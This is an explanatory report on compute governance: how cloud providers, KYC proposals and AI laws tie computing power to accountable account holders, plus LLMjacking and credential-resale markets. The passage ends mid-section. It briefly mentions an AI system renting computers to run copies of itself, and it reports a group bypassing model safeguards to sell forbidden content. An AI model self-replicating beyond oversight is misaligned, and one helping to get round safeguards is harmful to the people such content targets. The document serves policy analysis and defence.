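# Compute Governance and the Accountable Account Holder: Stolen Credentials, False Customers and Resold Computing Power

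## Why do rules on computing power need to know who holds the account?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power, or "compute", that developers use to train or run AI models, usually on specialised chips in data centers. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced of these chips. Governments have since adopted or proposed requirements to report very large training runs and requirements for cloud companies to check who their customers are. Such rules usually assume that someone can trace a large block of computing power to a person or company who will answer for it. When a developer rents its computers, that party is the account holder, the person or organisation whose name is on the account and the bill. The assumption sometimes fails because thieves run programs on other people's accounts, customers give false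 names, and firms rent computers to rent them out again.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the usual case for regulating AI through chips rather than training data or finished models. A large training run is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of chips in one data center and a great deal of electricity. A supplier can refuse someone a chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold. Inspectors can measure computing power. A small number of companies dominate key steps in making the chips, so a government needs only their cooperation.

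Most AI developers rent their computing power. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies own very little of that hardware and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. They usually do so through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents raw servers, storage and networking and runs its own software on them. When a customer pays for answers from a finished model instead, the seller runs the software. Ownership of the hardware is concentrated, with five companies holding about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

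The cloud provider is a natural checkpoint for computing power, much as a bank is for payments. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that providers take on the banks' "know your customer" (KYC) duty to verify who a customer is and watch for signs of risk. They also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a renter at any moment, while nobody can call back a chip after export.

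With rented chips, this advantage depends on the account matching the real user, because providers measure use by account and exclude people by closing accounts. If the two do not match, the provider measures the wrong party's computing and shuts out the wrong party.

### Counting computing power

Regulators usually state thresholds in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. When a training run exceeds a threshold, commonly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, a legal duty applies to the model or its developer. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

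A developer can work out its total from the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a common approximation: six FLOP for each token (a fragment of text) in training, multiplied by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) in use for that token. A cloud provider normally knows neither the tokens nor the parameters. It has to count from the chips:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

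Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. An H100 with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP each second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or roughly 70 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 7 million. Over ninety days, the larger run would occupy about 32,000 chips and the smaller one about 3,200.

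Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) treat 35 to 50 percent as the healthy range, but they measured an average near 20 percent over two weeks on a collection of NVIDIA's own clusters. The Beam developers reached 21 percent in steady training on a newer chip, and 18 percent when they included the slow periods after restarts. At 20 percent utilisation, the run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 140 million H100-hours, compared with 70 million at 40 percent. A provider that assumed 40 percent would therefore estimate that a customer running at 20 percent had done twice as much computing as it had.

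Peak speed is also easy to misjudge. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for the H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training, but that figure assumes the use of a shortcut for matrices with many zeros. The ordinary rate, which Pedersen and colleagues give, is 989 trillion. The chip also runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and the customer chooses the format in code that the provider does not normally read.

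Still, chip-hours set a firm ceiling on how much training a customer could have done. Even at perfect utilisation, training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 28 million H100-hours, so a customer who has used 5 million cannot have trained one on that account. High use is much weaker evidence that a customer did train such a model. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use can be two to four times the computing in the training run itself, because development involves repeated trials. A customer with 1.7 million H100s uses 10^26 FLOP in about forty hours at 40 percent utilisation, whether it is training one model, training fifty or answering questions from the public.

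### What a cloud provider can observe

Providers keep records to send bills, catch fraud and keep machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts these records by how far a customer could falsify them.

| Kind of information | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card, internet address, device | Much of it, yes |
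| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | In part, at a likely cost in performance |
| Chip measurements, which only some providers collect | Core activity, memory traffic | In part, at a likely cost in performance |
| Code, data, training settings | The model and what it learns from | Providers normally do not hold this |

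A provider has excellent evidence of how much computing power an account used, but rather poor evidence of who used it. A customer can hardly make 3,000 rented chips look like 300, but it can enter someone else's name.

The measurements in the middle rows can sharpen the chip-hour estimate. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of time that a chip's matrix-arithmetic units are busy by the chip's clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. In controlled tests, after one correction, the result was within two percentage points of the utilisation the software would calculate, without anyone touching the user's program. Patterns of power use and network traffic can also suggest whether a customer is training a model or running one.

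The bottom row is empty mostly by design. Customers pay for confidentiality, and their contracts generally bar the provider from looking at their code and data. The H100 can also isolate a workload in hardware, a feature NVIDIA calls confidential computing.

The provider sees that someone used a valid password or access key from a certain internet address at a certain time, but not who used it. Egan and Heim add that the user might not be a person, since an AI system might try to rent computers to run copies of itself. This is one of their reasons for insisting on a legitimate legal entity behind each large customer.

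### From the chips to a responsible party

Four things have to be true before a provider's records lead to the party a regulator is looking for:

1. Someone has added up all the computing that one user consumes.
2. The account holder operates the account.
3. The account holder's stated identity is true.
4. The account holder is also the end user, meaning the party that directs the computing and benefits from it.

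Each can fail while the other three hold. The cases below are invented.

A developer that wants to avoid reporting a training run of 10^26 FLOP could split it among five computing providers. It rents 32,000 chips from each in turn for eighteen days, using its own name every time, and moves the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider records about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which it does not have to report. Bankers call this structuring, after customers who split their transactions to stay under a $10,000 reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues think a single provider can spot it fairly easily across its own data centers, but when the work is spread over several companies, none of them knows the total. They recommend recording the rate of use as well as the total. In this example, the rate would reveal the scheme, because few customers rent 32,000 chips for any purpose, even for eighteen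 days.

Suppose a hospital's research group has a cloud account, and a staff member leaves an access key in a public file. A stranger finds the key and starts 200 chips on Friday night. By Monday the provider has accurately recorded 12,000 chip-hours under the hospital's name. The details it checked when the account was opened are all still correct, but they don't identify the stranger who used the chips.

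False papers break a different link in the chain, the one between the name on the account and a real person. A man opens an account as the director of a design firm, using a forged passport and a certificate for a company that does not exist. He controls the account and uses the computing himself, but an investigator who follows the name finds nobody. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that websites were already claiming to generate convincing images of fake identity documents with AI, and that the same methods might produce false business records.

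The last failure can happen without any forgery. A front company, properly registered in a permitted country, can pass every check, rent 4,000 chips for a year, and give the login to a foreign firm to which the provider could not lawfully have rented the chips. A reseller, which buys or leases capacity and rents it to others, may be honest and still leave the provider with one customer on its books and a hundred users it has never heard of. Egan and Heim propose that providers ask for a customer's beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control it, and look into anyone to whom the customer sublets. Asking about owners may expose a front company, but it does little about a reseller, whose owners can be respectable and have no idea what their own customers are doing.

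These failures call for different treatment because the account holder plays a different role in each. The hospital is an innocent victim that will probably complain when the bill arrives and has every reason to help an investigator. The front company is a willing participant that pays on time, so no complaint exposes the misuse. The forger leaves no real account holder to question, while the developer with five providers is itself the culprit and uses its own name. Stronger sign-in would have protected the hospital but would not have stopped the front company, which shares its login on purpose. A passport check might have caught the forger, but it would not have prevented the theft from the hospital, which had already passed one honestly.

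How much this matters depends on the rule. The thief used 12,000 chip-hours over the weekend, less than a five-hundredth of what a run of 10^25 FLOP needs. That is negligible for a reporting threshold, but it might breach a sanction that bars a particular organisation from using certain chips at all. So even if an unaccountable party can get some computing power, it may not be able to get enough to matter under a given rule.

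Egan and Heim suggest that the largest orders are less of a concern because the provider already knows who is buying. Such orders cost tens of millions of dollars, chips are scarce, and customers generally have to negotiate with a sales team. A forger would find it hard to get 30,000 chips this way, but the argument is weaker for a well-funded front company or a large reseller, since both can negotiate as a legitimate customer would.

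### Companies that own their chips

A company that trains on its own hardware has no cloud account, so none of the four links applies to it. Epoch AI presumes that Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions work mostly on chips that their parent companies own. No outside provider measures how those chips are used. A regulator has the record of chip sales, which puts an upper limit on how much computing the company could have done, and the company's own report of what it did.

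Such reports can be honest and still wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training job on 288 chips whose software reported 54 percent utilisation while the hardware counters indicated 26 percent, because the software's formula did not fit the model's design. Outsiders' estimates are no more accurate. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from models' test scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also listed 22 models that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP, but it could not confidently rule out that they were above it.

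Heim and colleagues also point out that when the provider and the developer are one firm, or close partners, both gain from a false report. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections, and they would not let a company escape its duties by calling its use internal. A register of chip sales would help as well, but its keepers would have to track a fast-growing market. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

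Companies' roles as owners and renters of computing power are also changing. SpaceX built data centers for its own models but now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it now has account holders to identify. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning more of their chips, and any training they moved onto those chips would no longer go through an outside provider's accounts.

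## Which laws and proposals rely on the account holder, and where do they stand?

Most schemes that would make cloud companies identify their customers have remained proposals. The main AI laws that use training-run thresholds instead place duties on the developer and rely on it to identify itself. The United States has also made customer checks a condition of some chip export licences.

### A compute threshold for customer checks

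Under Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme, a provider would run full identity checks only on customers whose use was on course to exceed a set total of floating-point operations (FLOP). They suggested starting at roughly the computing power used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which cost $50 million to train by the estimate they cite. Few customers would reach that threshold, and those that did could handle the paperwork. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if training methods became more efficient or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

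A company approaching the threshold would supply proof of incorporation, a tax number and lists of its directors and board members. It would also supply the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. The provider would check these details against official registries, ask in broad terms what the computing was for, and keep a record of the customers it served and those it refused. It would report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include being on a sanctions list, unexplained funding, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than leading models need.

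The government could then forbid providers from selling computing power above the threshold to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. In 2023 the export rules restricted advanced chips but not remote use of them. Egan and Heim preferred this narrow prohibition to a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds because they thought a complete ban would lose US companies business and push China towards its own suppliers.

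Egan and Heim gave most thought to adding up a user's computing. Each provider would have to detect a single customer posing as several, and providers would share information to catch a customer who spread work among them. Because the providers are competitors, US antitrust law might restrict such sharing, so they asked for official guidance. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the entries on both their customer lists without revealing the rest. But a developer that used a different front company at each provider might leave no common entry to find.

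To counter front companies, Egan and Heim relied on beneficial-ownership checks and on government spot checks, which are practical while large customers are few. They offered much less against stolen access. A provider would examine the customer at sign-up or near the threshold, but would not check again who was logged in. It would also watch for use that did not fit the customer's stated purpose. This might expose a thief, although they proposed it as a check on the customer.

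In an appendix, they conceded that a provider cannot know a customer's total in advance. They proposed alerts at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without having been checked. They expected this to work because nearly all customers would stay far below the threshold and a few would go far beyond it. That expectation looks weaker now that many businesses run AI models continuously. An account using 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation accumulates about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, whatever the workload. A lifetime total would eventually cover many medium-sized customers, so a workable rule would need a time limit or a measure of the rate of use. The alerts would also miss the developer in the earlier example who split a run of 10^26 FLOP among five providers, since each would record only 20 percent of the threshold.

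Chip-hours are little guide to what a customer is doing, so Egan and Heim treat them only as grounds for asking questions. They hope customers might eventually offer a "proof of training", which would confirm how they used the computing without exposing their code. Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover running finished models, and it would miss dangerous models small enough to train below the threshold.

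The history of banking gives some reason to doubt that rules alone would be enough. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

In 2024, Heim, Egan and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers. As well as keeping records, providers would help protect models from theft, check what customers told regulators, and enforce decisions by restricting access. Heim, Egan and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. A provider might, for example, withhold the chips for a large training run until the developer showed that it had notified the government.

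The proposal for compute providers to check developers' reports was a response to a perceived weakness in US policy. A 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but it did not set out how anyone would confirm the reports. Providers' usage records could supply independent evidence. Under the proposal, providers might report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, to protect privacy.

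They would reserve thorough identity checks for a small group of very large customers, mainly big corporations. A provider could apply to these customers the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer or its owners. That is proportionate for a contract worth tens of millions of dollars, but it does nothing about the small accounts that may be enough for hacking or sanctions evasion.

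The paper lists reliably linking cloud accounts to particular people and organisations among the unsolved technical problems. Its scheme depends on this weak connection, but limits the damage by asking for it in only a few cases.

They argue that a threshold slightly above the computing used for current models would be hard to evade by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten capable providers. This protection lasts only if the threshold rises as models grow. If it stayed at 10^26 FLOP, a developer could split a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP among three providers and keep each share below the threshold.

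The providers themselves would need supervision, perhaps through spot checks, a register of chip sales and eventually licences. Customers could move to countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues want an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Countries that control the supply of chips could withhold them from those that refused to join, though Heim and colleagues warn that this might damage the US chip industry.

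### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government's most detailed attempt to regulate cloud customers is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The rule combined identity checks for foreign customers of any size with reports on the largest foreign training runs.

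The combination of identity checks and AI reporting came from two executive orders. President Trump's Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Order 14110, of October 2023, called for reports when a foreign person used a US provider to train a large AI model that might help in cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to the customers of foreign resellers.

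**Customer identification.** Every US provider of IaaS would have to run a written customer identification program. The requirement would apply to providers of any size and would cover free trials. US resellers would have the same duties as the companies whose services they resell, but foreign subsidiaries of US companies would not count as US providers.

The provider would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would then verify foreign customers well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. Each provider could choose its own methods, using documents or other evidence. Its program would have to specify when to refuse, monitor more closely or close the account of a customer it could not verify. The provider would have to keep records for two years after the customer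 closed the account or last used it.

Providers did not have to verify customers who were US persons, unless a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or someone resold part of it to a foreigner. A foreign customer who convincingly posed as an American could therefore avoid the check designed to expose false identities. The Bureau recognised this problem and asked the public whether the required details would let providers tell foreign customers from domestic ones.

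In 2021 the Bureau received 21 comments on an early outline, some from people who thought that hackers would simply evade identity checks. Commenters also reported that providers usually asked for an email address and a means of payment but had no other common practice. The Bureau still decided not to require national identity numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

**Beneficial owners.** For a corporate customer, the provider would also have to identify anyone who exercised "substantial control" over the company or owned at least 25 percent of it, and verify the identities of those who were foreign. Five partners with 20 percent each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to find out which of them actually controlled the company. The rule would also require a procedure for customers to report changes of ownership, but a front company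 set up to hide its owner has no reason to report one.

**Foreign resellers.** A US provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a customer identification program that met the same standard. The provider would have to give the Bureau a copy of that program within ten days of a request, and certify it every year. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not following its program, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days. US law would reach the reseller's customers through a contract. The provider would still know those customers only through the reseller's checks, and it would have a commercial interest in keeping a large buyer.

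**Training reports.** A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule gave no figure in FLOP, and the Bureau planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them. Heim and colleagues note that Order 14110 used a figure of 10^26 operations.

The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner. It would give the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. Foreign resellers would send their reports to the US provider, which would pass them on. An American cloud company would also have to report giving computing credits to a foreign start-up as an investment, if it had reason to believe that the start-up would use them to train such a model.

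The duty depended on the provider's knowledge. "Knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, and the Bureau could infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider could not safely ignore an obvious training run, but one that was deceived by a front company, or saw only a fifth of a divided run, might have nothing to report. The provider would also have to rely largely on the customer for the run's size, dates and security arrangements.

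A provider could be exempted from the identification program by setting up an approved program to deter abuse. The deterrence program would look for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, or a complaint from a victim of identity theft. The provider might respond by contacting the customer, changing the passwords or suspending the account. Senior managers would have to oversee the deterrence program, and the Bureau would consider whether the company cooperated with law enforcement and joined an industry group for sharing threat data.

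The exemption works better against account hijacking than the main rule does. In the earlier hospital example, a provider that noticed 200 chips starting on a Friday night might have stopped the theft within hours. But the exemption weakens the check on identity. Exempt companies would still have to report foreign training runs, even though the identification rules would no longer require them to establish which customers were foreign. This would matter most for a training run assembled from many smaller accounts.

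Commerce could also order providers to restrict or close accounts linked to a particular foreign person or a whole country after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity. The order would lapse after a year unless renewed. As Heim and colleagues observe, this power would not let the government stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later. A company that broke the rules would face a civil fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

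No final version of the 2024 proposal appears to have followed. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports and the reseller duties, but his own 2021 order remained as a basis for the identity checks. The remote-access rule of November 2026 did not complete the proposal, because it is a set of export-licence requirements, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. In late 2026 the proposal is best described as pending but dormant, although AGORA's entry is too old to rule out a later withdrawal.

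### California's cluster clause

California came close to requiring checks on domestic customers as well. SB 1047, a bill the legislature passed in 2024, is best known for its safety duties on developers, but it also covered anyone operating a large "computing cluster". When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and contact information, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. For repeat customers, the operator would have had to do this before each such use. It would also have had to log the internet addresses and times of access, keep records for seven years for the state's attorney general, and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

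The covered models were mainly those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. This made the clause much narrower than the federal proposal, which had no minimum size for identity checks. But the clause was broader in covering American customers as well as foreign ones, so a front company registered in Delaware would have faced the same questions as one registered abroad.

Its definition of a cluster covered only machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic takes about 100,000 H100s, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP over ninety days needs only about 32,000 at 40 percent utilisation. A developer could therefore have trained a covered model on a cluster whose operator had no duty to ask who the developer was. Order 14110 used the same figures for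 a separate duty to report the existence of large clusters, and Heim and colleagues pointed out that the threshold would miss some facilities capable of training frontier models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the clause never took effect. SB 53, the narrower bill he signed a year later, has no equivalent clause.

### Laws that put the duty on the developer

Laws in the European Union, California and New York place their duties on the developer. Their thresholds count all the computing used to develop a model, wherever it took place. A developer that divides a training run among five cloud companies must still add up the pieces, and it cannot claim not to know the total. In principle this solves the problem of splitting, but developers calculate the totals themselves and nobody routinely checks them.

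The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used. The Act does not require a cloud company to tell the Commission about a customer that seems to have passed the threshold.

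California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. It uses the same 10^26 threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

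These laws rely on developers to identify themselves because only the developer reliably knows the total computing power used to train a model. This is reasonable for well-known companies, which could hardly hide from regulators while announcing models, seeking investors and selling to the public. Any dispute with them is likely to be about whether a particular model crossed the threshold.

Regulators might still find a model that its developer didn't report. In Europe, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to one it seems to have missed. The Commission can also demand documents and carry out its own evaluations. But someone has to suspect the model first, which could happen if it does well on public tests. Epoch AI's estimates from such scores are accurate enough to identify a model at ten times the threshold,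 but far too rough to identify one at 1.2 times.

Employees know more than outsiders about what their company is doing. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious dangers or violations, and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. These measures help against a company that hides one of its models. They are less promising against a small, loyal team, or a state-backed laboratory whose staff aren't covered by Californian law.

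Cloud records could then help investigators check a suspicion. If they already had a developer's name, they could seek its usage records from a provider, and a low enough total would rule out training there. The same search would prove little if the developer had used front companies or a reseller, because its name would not be on the accounts. These laws therefore still rely on the account holder when investigators need proof, with all the same weaknesses.

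A developer that never offers its model to anyone is harder still to find. The AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, so secret use elsewhere may fall outside it. SB 53 covers more in principle, because its definition of a developer includes someone who has only begun to train a frontier model. But with no product to test and no customers to complain, California would need an informant or records from outside the company to find the developer.

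### Customer checks as a condition of chip exports

The licensing rule of January 2026 requires buyers of chips in China to check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security previously refused licences to send advanced AI chips there by default. It now considers applications for some of these chips case by case, if the exporter and the buyer meet a list of conditions.

The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory speed below a set limit. TPP, the US export-control measure of a chip's computing speed, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. NVIDIA's H200 has the same computing speed with faster memory, and it falls within both limits. The chips must pass independent testing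 in the United States, and for each product, the computing power shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive.

The buyer must also have procedures for screening its own customers and preventing unauthorised remote access, because a Chinese company might buy chips lawfully and then rent them to an organisation that would not be allowed to buy them, such as one working for the military. The exporter has to show in its licence application that the buyer meets these requirements, but the buyer carries out the checks after the chips arrive.

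The condition takes effect earlier than a cloud provider's duty but is harder to enforce later. The Bureau can refuse a licence if the buyer's plans look inadequate, and refuse the next one if the buyer breaks its promises, but it cannot switch off chips already delivered. It also has to trust a Chinese operator to identify its customers honestly, including any that the Chinese government might not want named.

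The table sets out what each scheme takes for granted about the route from computing power to a responsible party.

| Scheme | Trigger | Who has the duty | Status in late 2026 | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Use approaching the level of a leading training run | Cloud provider | Research proposal | Providers can add up use; the customer's identity is true |
| Heim and colleagues | Very large computing use | Cloud provider | Research proposal | A few large customers can be tied reliably to their accounts |
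| US proposal of 2024: identity checks | Any foreign customer's account | US provider; foreign reseller through its contract | Apparently pending, dormant | Foreign customers are recognisable; the holder operates the account |
| US proposal of 2024: training reports | A large foreign training run, with the FLOP figure left to later rules | US provider, with reports from foreign resellers | Apparently pending, dormant; Order 14110 revoked | The provider sees the whole run and knows the end user |
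| SB 1047's cluster clause | Enough computing to train a covered model | Operator of a very large cluster | Vetoed in 2024 | The run is on one large cluster; the customer is the end user |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | Developer | In force | The developer adds up its computing and comes forward |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | In force | The developer adds up its computing and comes forward |
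| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, with a revenue test | Developer | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The developer adds up its computing and comes forward |
| US chip-licensing rule of January 2026 | Export to China of chips within set performance limits | Exporter and Chinese buyer | Issued January 2026 | The buyer screens its customers honestly and knows who uses the chips |

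## How often are cloud accounts hijacked, and what is the stolen computing power used for?

Nobody has published a reliable count of hijacked cloud accounts, but cloud providers and security companies keep finding new cases. Thieves who take computing power mostly want free use of a commercial AI model or servers for mining cryptocurrency. As in the earlier hospital example, the account holder is usually a genuine customer and the victim.

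A thief might gain three kinds of access to computing power. The first is to a hosted AI model, which runs on the seller's servers. The thief can send it questions at the victim's expense but cannot run other programs on the chips. The second is through a login that lets the thief start raw servers with AI chips and run anything on them. The third is to a machine that needs no login because its owner has left it open to the internet. A thief who wants to train a new model needs raw servers or an open machine, since a hosted model normally provides only answers.

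### Stolen access to AI models

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for the use of stolen credentials to run paid large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, at the victim's expense. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, described the company's first case in May 2024. Intruders took cloud credentials from a web system with a known security flaw and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's Amazon account. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services. At this stage it sent the models no real questions and only checked whether each credential worked and how much use it allowed. Brucato also found signs of a program that lets many people share a pool of accounts without seeing the credentials. This suggested that the intruders planned to sell access, though Brucato did not report seeing a sale.

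Brucato put the victim's possible loss at more than $46,000 a day. This was a worst case, worked out from Amazon's prices and limits. A customer could process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand, and Brucato assumed that a thief would use the whole allowance all day in four regions:

500 × $0.016 × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the figure to over $100,000 a day because newer models cost two to three times as much. Sysdig again calculated this figure rather than taking it from a victim's bill. It did observe more than 85,000 requests to Amazon's model service, including about 61,000 within three hours on July 11 and another 15,000 on July 24. Sysdig also reported a tenfold rise in requests during July, but those two bursts probably explain most of it.

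About 95 percent of the requests were role-play, in which a user chats with the model as if it were a fictional character, and most of these conversations were sexual. One user, however, was working in Russian on a university project about a chatbot that would show students their timetables and marks. Sysdig used names in the text to place this user at a university in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig believes the student reached the model through a bot hosted in another country. It also reports that thieves sell access to people banned by AI companies and to buyers in sanctioned countries, but the student is the only such user it describes in detail. The student used very little computing power but could still have got around a rule that bars people in a given country, because Amazon's records would have shown a permitted customer.

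Sysdig could read these requests only because the intruders had not checked whether the account was recording them. Other intruders check and either avoid accounts that record requests or turn the recording off. The sample therefore leans towards careless users and may be missing people with more serious purposes.

By September 2024, intruders had also begun enabling models that the victim had never requested. Amazon required customers to request access to each model and, for some models, to fill in a short form. Brucato considered this a minor delay for a thief. In a later case, an intruder accepted the terms for several Claude models in the victim's name. Asking customers what they want a model for is a weak safeguard against hijacking, because the thief can answer for the customer.

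### The resale market

By the end of 2025, resale had become an organised business. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that the authors' employer, the security company Pillar, observed through honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract intruders. Between December 2025 and January 2026 the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. Automated scanners looked for AI servers that their owners had left open. Usually two to eight hours later, machines linked to an online marketplace tested what each server could do. The marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 percent below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

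The 35,000 sessions show how persistently people search for open servers, but they are not a count of thefts, because they took place on decoys and a single scanner can produce thousands of sessions. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from what Cohen and Fogel consider a separate group, which was looking for ways into companies' internal systems. Many of the targets also gave access only to a model's answers, so a buyer could not have used those targets to train a model.

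Cohen and Fogel traced the marketplace to an online alias using a greeting on its administration page and technical details that matched those of another service. They did not identify the buyers. Some buyers may not know they are using stolen access, since a discount website that accepts PayPal can look like an ordinary reseller. Morin (2026) points out in *LLMjacking* that a buyer no longer needs any technical skill.

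Evidence on losses from 2026 is stronger than Sysdig's figures from 2024 because it covers charges that thieves actually ran up. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant, its incident-response business, investigated for customers. The victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, and worked in finance, retail, technology and transport. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases. For some organisations they reached $1 million, according to *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026). These are the worst cases among companies that called in investigators, so they are a poor guide to a typical loss.

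Sellers now pool stolen credentials in "LLM mixers", underground services that resell access to the models behind them (Juma, 2026, *The LLMJacked cloud bill is affecting SA organisations*). *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that one service offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Pooling makes users harder to trace because one buyer's questions may pass through many victims' accounts, each of which may also carry questions from other buyers. A provider that closes one hijacked account may therefore slightly disrupt dozens of buyers without stopping any of them.

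Companies have made hijacking easier by keeping many credentials in one place. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at three AI systems. One was a gateway, a program that connects a company's staff and software to several AI models. The intruders wanted to steal credentials, keep their access and make money from the computing power.

### A lawsuit that unmasked some of the sellers

Microsoft has gone further than most companies in identifying the people behind a resale network. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia. It alleged that a group it calls Storm-2139 had collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own, and bypassed the models' safeguards. The group then sold access with instructions for making forbidden content, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities.

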